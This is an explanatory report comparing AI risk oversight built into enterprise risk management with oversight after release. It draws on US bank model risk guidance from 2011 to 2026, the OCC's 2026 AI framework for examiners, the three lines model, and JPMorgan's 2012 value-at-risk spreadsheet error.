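# Where AI risk oversight sits in a firm: inside enterprise risk management or after release

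## Two designs for AI oversight and how to compare them

AI risk oversight means deciding whether an AI system that a firm builds or uses may go into use, watching how it behaves there, and correcting or withdrawing it when it goes wrong. Banks, hospitals, social media companies and developers of large language models all do some version of this work. They organise it very differently, but two designs recur. Under **embedded oversight**, the firm's standing risk, compliance and validation functions review AI systems, normally before use and then at intervals, much as they would review a new kind of loan or a new supplier. Under **after-release oversight**, the firm relies mainly on monitoring, complaints, incident reports and correction once a system is in use.

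Neither design is sufficient on its own. An AI system learns its behaviour from data, so nobody can predict from how it was built how it will handle every case, and testing before release covers only a sample. Use after release brings up the cases that testing missed, but any faults then affect people before reviewers find them.

### One loan model, two routes

Suppose a bank wants a model that uses loan applicants' income, debts and repayment history to estimate how likely each is to default. The bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above a cut-off. Under embedded oversight, its steps can follow the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), non-binding advice that three US regulators issued jointly in April 2026. One of the three, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), withdrew its separate 1997 guidance on credit scoring at the same time, according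 to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), so loan models now get the same general treatment as other models.

The lending team starts with a written statement of what the model is for. Its developers test the model on applicants left out of the training data and on data from later months. The bank enters the model in its inventory. The model then goes through **model validation**, a critical review of whether a model works as intended and where its limits lie, by people independent enough to be objective. The validators check whether the assumptions and data suit the purpose, including whether the people in the training data resemble those who will now apply. They also compare the model's estimates with what borrowers actually did. If they find that its estimates are inaccurate for self-employed applicants, they may approve it for salaried applicants only or send it back.

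All this generally happens before first use. The Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may force a bank to start using a model early. The bank should then tell users about the model's known limits and either restrict its use or monitor it more closely. Monitoring continues after launch, and results outside the bank's thresholds may lead it to recalibrate or rebuild the model. So at this bank at least two groups see the model before any customer does, and the validators can hold it back if they have the authority to enforce a refusal. US regulators call such review "effective challenge".

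At a second lender, which relies on after-release oversight, the team that built the model also tests and launches it. Risk and compliance staff learn of it from the launch notice, if at all. The team then watches a dashboard of approval rates and defaults. Suppose the model has learned to treat a gap in employment as a bad sign, and so refuses many parents returning to work who would have repaid. The dashboard may well look normal, because the overall approval rate is on target and refused applicants have no repayment record that could prove the refusal wrong. The first signal has to come from outside. One applicant complains, and the complaints desk handles it as a single case. Months later a regulator or a journalist connects several such cases, and the head of lending orders a **rollback**, meaning that the team withdraws the new version and restores the earlier one. If the model wrongly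 refused 20 people a week and the pattern took half a year to surface, the lender would have wrongly turned away about 520 people.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of AI risks for use in audits, says systems discriminate in this way because "no process required fairness validation before deployment", not because bias is unsolvable. That is a judgement from audit experience, and a count of cases would be stronger evidence. The first bank's validators might also have missed the fault. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, and wrongly refusing a creditworthy applicant costs the bank only a little lost interest. A validator who works strictly to that definition will therefore check for defaults the model failed to predict more closely than for unfair refusals, unless the compliance department asks about refusals because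 of discrimination law.

Oversight after release can involve much more than monitoring a dashboard and handling complaints. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of a hospital that uses AI on head CT scans. The hospital's oversight committees and clinical safety boards run scheduled audits and follow set protocols for investigating incidents, which can lead to an order to retrain or withdraw the system. The hospital is also constrained by limited resources, dependence on the vendor, and poor IT.

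### Enterprise risk management and the three lines

**Enterprise risk management** (ERM) is the process by which a firm identifies, measures and limits all its risks together and reports them to its board. The best-known account of it comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body funded by five accounting and auditing associations. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) describes ERM as the culture, capabilities and practices with which a firm manages risk as it sets and carries out its strategy, and stresses that it is "not a function or department". *Statements of Position* (July 2026 version), from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, similarly describes ERM as a coordinated set of activities for identifying, assessing, managing, monitoring and reporting risks.

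A firm puts AI inside enterprise risk management (ERM) by assessing AI risks together with its other risks. If ERM has no office of its own, moving a team will not achieve this. A bank, for example, lists the danger of a bad loan model alongside fraud and interest-rate losses and rates them all on a common scale. The board then compares the total with the amount of risk it has agreed to accept. Without this process, the head of lending may understand the model's weaknesses while the board learns of them only from press reports.

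The **three lines model** is the usual way to describe who does what within this process. The IIA first published it in 2013, revised it in 2020 and replaced it with a new statement in July 2026. The first line runs the business. At the bank, it includes the lending team, which makes the loans and owns the risk that its model is wrong. The second line consists of specialists in risk, compliance and, in most banks, model validation, who offer expertise, monitor the first line and challenge it. The third line is **internal audit**, which is independent of management and tells the board whether risk controls work. Internal auditors would check whether the validators do their job properly and whether the lending team follows the bank's policy, but they would not normally validate the loan model again.

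Reporting lines matter as much as duties. The first and second lines are both part of management, which reports to the board, usually through the chief executive. The head of internal audit reports directly to the board, which appoints and dismisses that person, approves the audit plan, and can meet the auditors without management present. A chief risk officer may also have a direct line to the board, and some financial regulators require one. Even so, the IIA said in the 2020 version that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", because they take part in management's decisions.

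This makes it hard to find a reviewer who is both independent and able to stop a system. The validators who can hold back the loan model work for the same chief executive who wants it launched. The internal auditors do not work for the chief executive, but they protect their independence by declining to take management decisions, so they cannot halt the launch and can only tell the board. The board is independent and has the power to stop the launch, but it meets only a few times a year.

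The 2026 statement keeps this structure. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, notes that the statement retains internal audit's reporting line to the board and expects second-line specialists to keep enough distance from the first line to spot emerging risks. But it describes the second line broadly. The risk commentator Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, complains that finance, information security and even production supervisors could now count as second line. An AI developer's safety team is similarly hard to classify, because it often builds a system's safeguards and also criticises the system. The model has drawn heavier criticism than this, much of it from banking, where JPMorgan's 2012 trading losses severely tested it.

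In 2020, the IIA said that the three lines are roles rather than departments and that all of them operate at the same time, and it warned against treating them as gates that a system passes through in order. A firm could fill all three roles perfectly and still do most of its checking after release.

### Where the reviewer sits and when the review happens

The contrast between the two designs therefore mixes the question of where in the firm the reviewer sits with the question of when in the system's life the review happens. The reviewer can sit in a standing risk function that handles every kind of risk or in a separate team that handles only AI. Embedded oversight combines a standing function with early review. After-release oversight commonly leaves the system with the people who built it and corrects problems late. Some firms combine location and timing in other ways.

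Advisers disagree about where AI risk oversight should sit. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, argued that large technology companies should widen the duties of their existing risk teams, because a new team just for AI could leave it unclear who is responsible. Spink and Davis (2025), in *Designing AI Governance Structures*, instead recommend that most organisations, above all those investing heavily in AI, start with a dedicated AI body and fold its work into ordinary risk management as they gain experience. In their view, existing functions often inherit AI oversight by default and lack the expertise for it. They cite a survey by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, which found the job most often with privacy teams (22%) or legal and compliance teams (22%), and with IT in 17% of cases. The survey may well over-represent organisations with privacy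 teams, given who ran it. Placing oversight in IT is a particular concern because the same team may then both install the AI and oversee it.

Neither side has much evidence about outcomes. Spink and Davis cite a review by Australia's financial regulator of 624 uses of AI at 23 licensed firms, in which the most mature firms had AI committees and the less mature ones relied on existing frameworks. But if having a committee helped a firm to count as mature, the finding is partly circular. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. The Federal Reserve holds that the quality of a validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the risk function is organised, which would make the choice between the two designs less important. That seems right, but the Federal Reserve also warns in the same guidance of conflicting incentives between model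 developers and validators, and how a firm is organised can ease or worsen those conflicts.

Crossing the two questions gives four cells, and most of the cases can go into one of them.

| | Review mainly before release | Review and correction mainly after release |
|---|---|---|
| **Standing risk function** | US bank rules for models; JPMorgan's value-at-risk model; Meta's internal risk reviews | A hospital sepsis alert; recalls of AI medical devices |
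| **Separate AI or product team** | Frontier developers' release decisions | ChatGPT's flattering update; Grok's image tools |

The top left cell is purely embedded oversight, and the bottom right is after-release oversight. JPMorgan's model, which estimated how much a trading portfolio might lose, belongs with the bank rules because the bank had a standing function for reviewing such models. The sepsis alert warns staff that a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to infection. Both the alert and the device recalls come from medicine, where standing safety and quality functions do much of their work once a product is in use.

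A **frontier developer** is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies test their models before release, but mostly outside what a bank would recognise as enterprise risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety frameworks of twelve AI providers and found that none had a central function coordinating all its AI risk management. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes auditors who would examine the models, the systems around them and the company's governance. This would move these firms some way towards the top row.

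Two cases do not fit a single cell. The European Union's rules require checks both before and after release, so they belong in both columns. A study of 480 AI incidents is about who finds failures, regardless of which design the firm had chosen.

Most firms also combine cells. Spink and Davis recount that the Australian Tax Office first put AI under its existing risk and strategy committees and later added a dedicated data and analytics committee. They also describe a common hybrid in which a central AI body approves high-risk uses and business units approve the rest. Even when a firm has many checks, the people who carry them out may not coordinate. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey in which only 9% of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals reported a mature effort to coordinate the work of these functions.

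In practice, the two designs differ in whether the firm relies mainly on review before release or on monitoring and correction afterward. A rough test is what happens when reviewers object. The firm relies on review if launches wait for the reviewers' approval and they sometimes refuse it. If launches go ahead on schedule despite objections, the firm relies on monitoring and correction, however many validators it employs.

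### Five questions for every case

A bank's trading model and a chatbot's image generator have little in common technically. The same five questions can be put to both:

1. Who reviewed the system, and when?
2. Who found the fault, and how long after it began?
3. Who had the power to stop the system?
4. Who answered for the failure?
5. How did the firm recover, and what did it change?

The first two concern **detection**, meaning the discovery of a fault by anyone. Detection time is measured from when the fault begins, not from when the firm first hears of it, because otherwise a lender that ignored complaints for six months would look quick. Who finds the fault also matters, whether a validator, a customer or a reporter, because a firm that depends on outsiders cannot control how soon they notice. The comparison needs to allow throughout for a bias in public records, which hold many of the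 failures of early review and few of its successes. When a validator sends a loan model back, the result is an internal memo that nobody outside the bank will read, but when a model refuses the wrong people, there may be a lawsuit and a headline.

**Accountability** means that a particular person or body must explain a failure to someone who can impose consequences. The third and fourth questions belong together because their answers often differ. If validators approved the faulty loan model, the head of lending can say that the risk team approved it, while the validators can say that the first line owns the risk. After-release oversight may make accountability clearer, because where one executive built, launched and ran the product, there is nobody else to blame. But under either design, many firms have not settled who is accountable. In a 2025 Australian survey cited by Spink and Davis,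 77% of organisations rated themselves capable of building responsible AI systems, but only 25% had clearly designated who was responsible for doing so.

**Resilience** is the ability to limit the harm from a failure, restore a working service and change whatever let the fault through. (COSO uses "enterprise resilience" more broadly, for a firm's ability to anticipate and respond to change of any kind.) The fifth question is about resilience, but the third is also relevant. If only a committee may switch off the loan model, and it meets on Thursdays, a fault that surfaces on a Friday runs for six more days. Rollback also requires a usable earlier system, so a lender that has retired its old scoring system and let go the staff who understood it may have to choose between using a faulty model and not lending at all. Even if the lender can restore the old model, someone still has to find the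 520 people whom the new one refused and reopen their applications.

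## US bank rules for models and AI, 2011 to 2026

Embedded oversight is most developed in banking, where firms use statistical estimates to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold. Banks call their version **model risk management**, the practice of controlling losses caused by wrong or misused models. The OCC published advice on validating models in 2000. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which widened that advice to cover how banks build, use and govern models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve supervisory letter number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another federal bank regulator, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, SR 26-2.

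*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in the trade newspaper American Banker, traces the 2011 guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks had relied on risk and valuation models that underestimated how much losses would coincide under stress, and too few independent people had challenged those models.

### Effective challenge

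The remedy the Federal Reserve and OCC set out in 2011 was **effective challenge**, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. They wrote that it depends on incentives, competence and influence, any of which can be missing while the others are in place. A skilled validator whose bonus rises with the number of loans has a reason to overlook a fault. An analyst in a separate department may have no such reason, but the head of lending can ignore the analyst's memo. The regulators therefore wanted challengers to be separate from developers, with well-designed pay and explicit authority backed by senior management.

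They also explained that a model's users cannot do this job alone because they are less likely to challenge a result that favours them. If a loan model underestimates defaults, the lending team approves more loans and meets this year's targets, while the losses arrive next year. Nobody on the team has much reason to complain, and the good results may persuade them that the model is safe. Traders at JPMorgan had a similar reason to welcome a new risk model before the bank's 2012 losses.

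The 2026 guidance keeps all three conditions but drops the advice on pay.

### One credit model from inventory to audit

Regulators let each bank design its own process, so this example, with invented figures, shows only one way to apply the 2026 guidance. A bank with $80 billion in assets wants a model to estimate the chance that a personal-loan applicant will default within a year. It expects to use the model for about $6 billion of lending.

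The developers enter the model in the bank's inventory while they are still building it, recording its purpose, owner, data sources and known weaknesses. The inventory also helps the bank see risks that validating each model separately would miss. If the loan, credit-card and fraud models all take income figures from the same outside supplier, an error by that supplier will distort all three. The Federal Reserve counts such shared dependencies as aggregate model risk and advises banks to assess them as well as the risk of each model.

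Next the bank rates the model's materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions rely on its output. With $6 billion of lending at stake, the loan model rates high. A model for a $20 million staff-loan scheme might rate as immaterial, in which case the bank may simply list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it important. Materiality is separate from inherent risk, which grows with complexity, weak data and the number of assumptions, so a simple model can be highly material. Because the bank's rating determines how thorough the later checks will be, a lending team in a hurry has a reason to argue for a low one.

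The validators then examine the model's conceptual soundness, meaning the reasoning behind its design. They ask why the developers chose these variables and this method, what they assumed, and where the data came from. Here the data cover 2021 to 2024 and include only people to whom the bank lent, so they contain no deep recession and no applicants whom the old system refused. If the developers used a machine-learning method that no simple theory explains, the Federal Reserve suggests other checks. The validators can measure how much each input changes the result, or compare the model with another one. If a plain regression performs nearly as well, they can ask what the bank gains from the extra complexity.

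Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what borrowers did. Suppose the validators take 10,000 loans, all now over a year old, that the developers kept out of the training data. The estimates average 3%, which implies 300 defaults, but 420 borrowers defaulted. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would typically shift the total by about 17, the square root of 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97. Defaults cluster in bad times, so chance can shift the total by more than that, but a gap of 120 still needs an explanation.

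The validators find one when they split the loans by type of borrower. Among 8,500 salaried borrowers, the model predicted 240 defaults and 250 occurred, a difference well within chance. Among 1,500 self-employed borrowers, it predicted 60 and 170 occurred. Raising every estimate by 40% would correct the total, but the model would then predict 336 defaults among the salaried, far too many, and 84 among the self-employed, about half the true number.

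The model may still rank self-employed applicants correctly from safest to riskiest. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC distinguished accuracy, which matters when a model forecasts values, from discriminatory power, which matters when it ranks risks. The bank could reasonably use the model to choose which self-employed applicants an underwriter should examine first, but not to set their interest rates. For the same reason, the regulators say that even a sound model carries high risk if a bank misuses it.

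The findings go to whoever approves models. The regulators do not specify who that should be, and the 2026 guidance gives validators no veto. It describes challengers with enough standing and influence "to effect any change". In 2011 the regulators had also listed "the authority to restrict model usage" as part of governance. At this bank, a committee approves the model only for salaried applicants borrowing up to $30,000. It could instead have allowed an overlay, a manual correction to the output, that multiplied the estimates for self-employed applicants by 2.8. If the lending team wants to use the model for small-business loans, it should first ask for further analysis, because the validators never tested that use.

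Validation normally comes before a model's first use, but if an urgent business need leads a bank to use the model first, the Federal Reserve sets no deadline for finishing validation. A bank that often used this exception would in effect be overseeing its models after release, even if it had a full validation department.

Monitoring begins at launch. A default within a year can take up to a year to show up, so the bank also tracks earlier signs, such as payments missed in the first three months and changes in who applies. A new marketing partner, for example, might send thousands of applicants with short credit histories, a group that was rare in the training data. The bank decides in advance what will trigger action. It might require the developers to review the model if defaults run 25% above prediction for two quarters.

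When a bank buys a model, the vendor may keep the code and training data secret. The Federal Reserve still considers validation important in that case, whether the bank's own staff or outsiders do it. The validators have to rely more on outcomes analysis because they can see less of the design.

Internal auditors then check whether the process worked. They might sample 200 recent loans and find that nine went to self-employed applicants despite the committee's limit. The bank would have failed to enforce its own decision, even though the model's behavior had not changed. The Federal Reserve describes this role for banks "where internal audit is part of" model risk management, so it does not assume that every bank involves its auditors.

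### From expectations to advice

Much of this process would have been familiar to a validator in 2011. In 2026, the regulators made a larger change to which banks the advice is meant for and to the consequences of not following it.

| | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Banks** | All banks, with simpler steps for those that use few models | Most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets |
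| **What counts as a model** | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Complex quantitative methods; simple arithmetic and fixed rules without statistical, economic or financial theory are out |
| **Consequences in view** | Financial loss, poor decisions, damage to reputation | "Adverse financial consequences" |
| **Independence** | Separation from developers strengthens the incentive to challenge | Enough independence to stay objective; quality depends on rigour, not organisational structure |
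| **Force** | Regulators refer to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance in itself |

The guidance may still be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if it has many complex models or activities beyond ordinary community banking. The OCC had already begun to relax its approach in 2025, when it told community banks that the older guidance did not require them to validate models every year. This suggests that some banks or examiners had thought it did.

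The narrower view of harm also fits a wider move away from reputation risk in bank supervision. In 2011 the regulators listed damage to a bank's reputation among the results of model risk. By June 2026 the OCC had issued a notice on removing references to reputation risk from bank supervision (*2026 Bulletins*, 2026). Apart from discrimination law, bad press was one of the few reasons for a risk department to care about a fault such as unfairly refusing loan applicants.

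The regulators now state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Under a footnote, supervisors may still act on violations of law or on "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". An examiner therefore cannot fault a bank merely for skipping a step in the guidance, and has to argue that skipping it broke the law or made the bank unsafe. That is probably easier to show after a loss than before one. If so, the change moves the regulators' own supervision somewhat towards the after-release design, though they still recommend early review to banks.

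The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and promote risk-based examination. It has also proposed applying its risk-governance standards to fewer large banks, though it said it expected the newly exempt ones to keep robust practices (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It has revised its enforcement policy too, to focus examiners on issues that materially affect a bank's safety, soundness and compliance with the law, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. Under the revised policy, the OCC may take enforcement action against a large or complex bank over practices it would tolerate at a community bank, so large banks have more reason than small ones to keep their validators.

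### The missing guidance on generative AI

In another footnote to SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies exclude generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, from the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers conventional statistical models and other kinds of AI.

In a lending department, the guidance covers a machine-learning model that estimates defaults, but not a language model that summarises an applicant's bank statements for the underwriter or an agent that requests missing documents and sends out offers. Yet a bad summary could lead to the same wrong refusal as a bad estimate. The agencies say that banks should use their own risk management to determine the controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. The 2011 text had a comparable gap because it covered only methods with quantitative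 output, but the Federal Reserve and OCC said then that more qualitative approaches should also go through "a rigorous control process".

In April the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request invites comments and creates no duties. The consultancy CRA still described it as planned on 9 July, in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and there is no clear sign that the agencies have issued it since. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reports that regulators had signalled that definitive guidance was impractical because the technology was changing too fast.

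The US Treasury also issued an AI vocabulary and an AI risk management framework for financial firms in February 2026, the first two of six planned resources (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026, *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*). In September, the umbrella group of state bank regulators published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so the playbook could reach many banks below the $30 billion line.

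Federal examiners also acted without waiting for written guidance. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three US regulators, among them the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

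On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title comes from a recent executive order, but the bulletin concerns AI in general. The OCC defines super intelligence as the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Because SR 26-2 already covers conventional models, the OCC considers the new framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems.

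The OCC says examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category, and banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it, meaning a statement of how much AI risk the board will accept. If a chatbot gives a customer false information about fees, the bank has a compliance problem, and if an agent pays the wrong person, it has an operational loss. The bank should identify, measure and control AI's contribution to such risks through its existing risk management framework. This approach follows the reasoning of enterprise risk management and makes a separate AI department unnecessary, though it does not forbid one. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists a board-level appetite for AI risk among the optional steps.

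The framework has sixteen components in six groups that the OCC calls pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. For example, suppose a bank wants an AI agent to handle borrowers' requests to postpone a loan payment.

Purpose concerns what the agent may do. The bank might let it postpone one payment of up to $500 and read the borrower's loan account, but bar it from changing the interest rate. The bank would also write down when the agent must pass a request to a person. Risk concerns the consequences of a wrong decision. A payment postponed by mistake is easy to reverse, but a wrongful refusal may push a borrower into default and damage their credit record for years.

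Control includes data, privacy and security, but the hardest part is the role of people. Morrison Foerster distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. If the agent receives 2,000 requests a day and a careful review takes three minutes, keeping a human in the loop requires 100 hours of work a day, or about 13 full-time staff. Many banks would choose to watch instead. But when an agent decides in seconds, a supervisor cannot stop an individual bad decision and can only suspend the agent once a pattern appears. Choosing between the two roles is therefore a smaller version of the choice between checking a system before use and correcting it afterwards.

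For oversight, the bank names an executive and an owner for the agent, and monitors rare but serious errors as well as average performance. For resilience, it prepares for the agent to fail. It might test whether it can suspend the agent on a Friday evening, send requests to a call centre, and trace the borrowers the agent wrongly refused. For assurance, it gathers evidence that the controls keep working, including tests, records, vendor checks and internal audit.

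The OCC also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. It suggests that a bank can classify uses by their potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", meaning how far decisions pass from people to the system. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Such a fixed set of rules would usually not count as a model under SR 26-2, so the November framework covers a risk that the April guidance mostly leaves out.

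A higher tier may call for tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank might also weigh whether it can reverse a decision and how sensitive the data are. The payment agent would be in a higher tier than a drafting assistant, and higher still if the bank raised its limit from $500 to $50,000, even though the software would be the same. The bank might then reassess it, since the OCC envisions an assessment after any material change as well as before deployment.

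The OCC's framework for examiners sets no supervisory expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). Many probably will anyway, because their risk managers can read what examiners may ask and few will want to be unprepared. Banks typically comply closely with guidance of this kind even though it lacks the force of a rule (Schroeder, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, 2026). The OCC has said it will update the framework regularly.

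### The dispute over flexibility

Critics of the April guidance mostly accept that SR 11-7 fitted generative AI badly. The American Banker article concedes that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing their careful use, but objects that the regulators removed a framework "without replacing it". Under SR 11-7, a model had an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. Any of these may be hard to identify for AI agents, because several agents can work in sequence, each using the output of the one before.

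Suppose four agents in turn read an applicant's documents, verify income, estimate risk and write the offer, and each is right 97% of the time. If their errors are independent and no agent corrects an earlier one, the whole chain is right 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%, of the time. A validator who tested each agent separately would approve all four and miss that roughly one application in nine goes wrong. The article also cites a finding from Galileo, which sells tools for testing and monitoring AI, that a single compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. That figure is weak evidence of how often such failures happen in banks. The regulators tell banks to assess dependencies among models, but in guidance that excludes agents.

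The article also argues, less convincingly, that the new guidance may also carry more weight than its label suggests. It cites a conclusion by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that SR 11-7 was legally a rule. But that conclusion was about the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress. It does not show that banks had to obey SR 11-7, and in 2026 the agencies expressly said that non-compliance would not lead to criticism.

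The American Bankers Association welcomed the April guidance, saying it made room for responsible innovation. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours a lighter regulatory touch for low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman*. Their case is strongest for tools such as a drafting assistant, where a full validation could cost more than any likely error. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, accepts that federal guidance did not set rules but argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. Stanley concludes from the same lack of rules that banks must still deal with the risks, whether or not anyone has told them how.

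The November framework addresses much of the criticism about content by covering agents, accountability, testing and recovery, all of which critics had found missing. It does less to strengthen the force of the guidance, because it is a resource for the OCC's own examiners, who do not supervise every bank, and each bank still classifies its own systems. A bank with a strong validation department will probably extend its methods to agents without being told to. This is less likely at banks where the lending or technology team has more influence than the validators. The prospect of criticism from an examiner used to give validators at those banks some of the standing that effective challenge requires, but since April it has been harder for them to say with confidence that the regulator will object.

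The United Kingdom has kept more of that pressure. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It also sets expectations, and it applies only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. For those firms it is much more demanding than SR 26-2. The PRA expects the board to set an appetite for model risk and the firm to assess itself against the principles every year. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so a system that produces text may be covered. CRA describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. The EU goes further than either country by writing duties for AI credit scoring into law.

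US guidance and the PRA's expectations differ most clearly on accountability. American Banker ends by asking whether a bank could name the person answerable for each AI agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call. US guidance recommends clear responsibilities but lets a bank spread them across committees. The PRA expects a firm to give a named senior manager overall responsibility for model risk management, and can take action against that manager personally. This does not identify an owner for every agent, but it gives the manager a strong reason to know who the owners are.

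## JPMorgan's value-at-risk model, 2012

When US regulators set out effective challenge in April 2011, JPMorgan Chase already had a department for it, the Model Review Group, which was separate from the trading desks and had to approve risk models before the bank used them. On 30 January 2012 the group approved a new model for a portfolio of credit derivatives traded by a small team in London. The bank's reported risk on that business fell by about half overnight, while the portfolio was growing fast. The portfolio later lost about $6.2 billion.

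The model was a conventional statistical one, with no AI in it, but few validations of any kind have left such a full public record. A task force of JPMorgan managers published a report of about 130 pages in January 2013. In March 2013 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations followed with *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, about 300 pages long with 600 pages of exhibits. (Rival traders had nicknamed the man behind the positions the London Whale.)

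The task force was investigating its own employer. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called the result an inside job and pointed to a sentence in which the task force said its views on Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, were consistent with the conclusions he had already reached about himself. This is a good reason to distrust the report on the conduct of senior managers, but a weaker reason to distrust its findings on the model, which embarrass the bank and are much the same as those Senate investigators reached using the bank's documents.

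### A breached limit

The portfolio belonged to the Chief Investment Office, the unit that invested deposits the bank had not lent out. It held credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance against borrowers failing to pay. Most of the swaps covered indices of companies. The office had started the portfolio to protect against a credit crisis, but by early 2012 its traders were both buying and selling this insurance in very large amounts.

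JPMorgan limited such positions partly by their **value at risk** (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days. At a 95% confidence level, a one-day VaR of $100 million means that the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in twenty. VaR does not measure how large those losses will be. If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the 95% VaR is 1.645 times their standard deviation, the usual measure of volatility. Halving the estimated volatility therefore halves the VaR.

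*JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019) recounts that the Chief Investment Office exceeded its VaR limit on four consecutive days in January 2012. According to the Senate report, the office's limit was $95 million, and its positions also pushed the whole bank over a limit of $125 million. The office could have sold some positions, but the bank's risk managers instead asked Dimon to raise the bank-wide limit to $140 million until the end of the month, and told him that an improved model was coming. Dimon approved the increase.

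The office had begun work on the improved model in 2011, partly because international capital rules were changing. The traders believed, perhaps sincerely, that the old model overstated their risk. But they were also over their risk limit, and a model that produced a lower number would put them back under it without selling anything.

### How the model passed review

The quantitative analyst in London who built the model had never built a VaR model before and, in the task force's view, had too little support. The analyst also reported to a trader on the portfolio whose risk the model measured. On 23 January that trader e-mailed the analyst to "keep the pressure on" the validators, in a passage quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. The task force found some evidence that the Model Review Group sped up its work as a result, and thought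 the group may have become more willing to overlook the operational flaws it encountered.

The model ran through a chain of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied figures by hand from one to the next. The reviewers noticed this and called the process error-prone. They also settled for limited back-testing, which compares a model's past estimates with what the portfolio then gained or lost.

The reviewers approved the model anyway, on condition that the office automate the calculation. Conditional approval is normal and often sensible, but the task force concluded that the reviewers had no basis for believing that the office could automate on the agreed timetable. Nobody followed up to check whether the office had done so, and it had not. The Chief Investment Office's own risk managers might have checked, but the task force found that they saw themselves as consumers of the model and took little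 responsibility for running it.

This case does not fit neatly into the earlier distinction between relying on review and relying on correction. The launch waited for the reviewers' approval, but nobody enforced the conditions attached to it, so from 30 January the bank was in practice depending on someone noticing a problem later.

### Dividing by the sum

The best-known fault was a division error in a spreadsheet. To estimate volatility, the spreadsheet calculated the relative change in certain market-derived rates from one date to the next. It divided the difference between the new and old rates by their sum, when the analyst had meant to divide by their average.

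When a rate moves from 1.9% to 2.1%, the difference is 0.2 and the average is 2.0, so the relative change is 10%. Dividing by the sum, 4.0, gives 5% instead. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the error halved every change it affected. Radamisto's *The Importance of Excel* (2013) quotes the task force's judgment that this probably had the effect of "muting volatility by a factor of two" and lowering the VaR.

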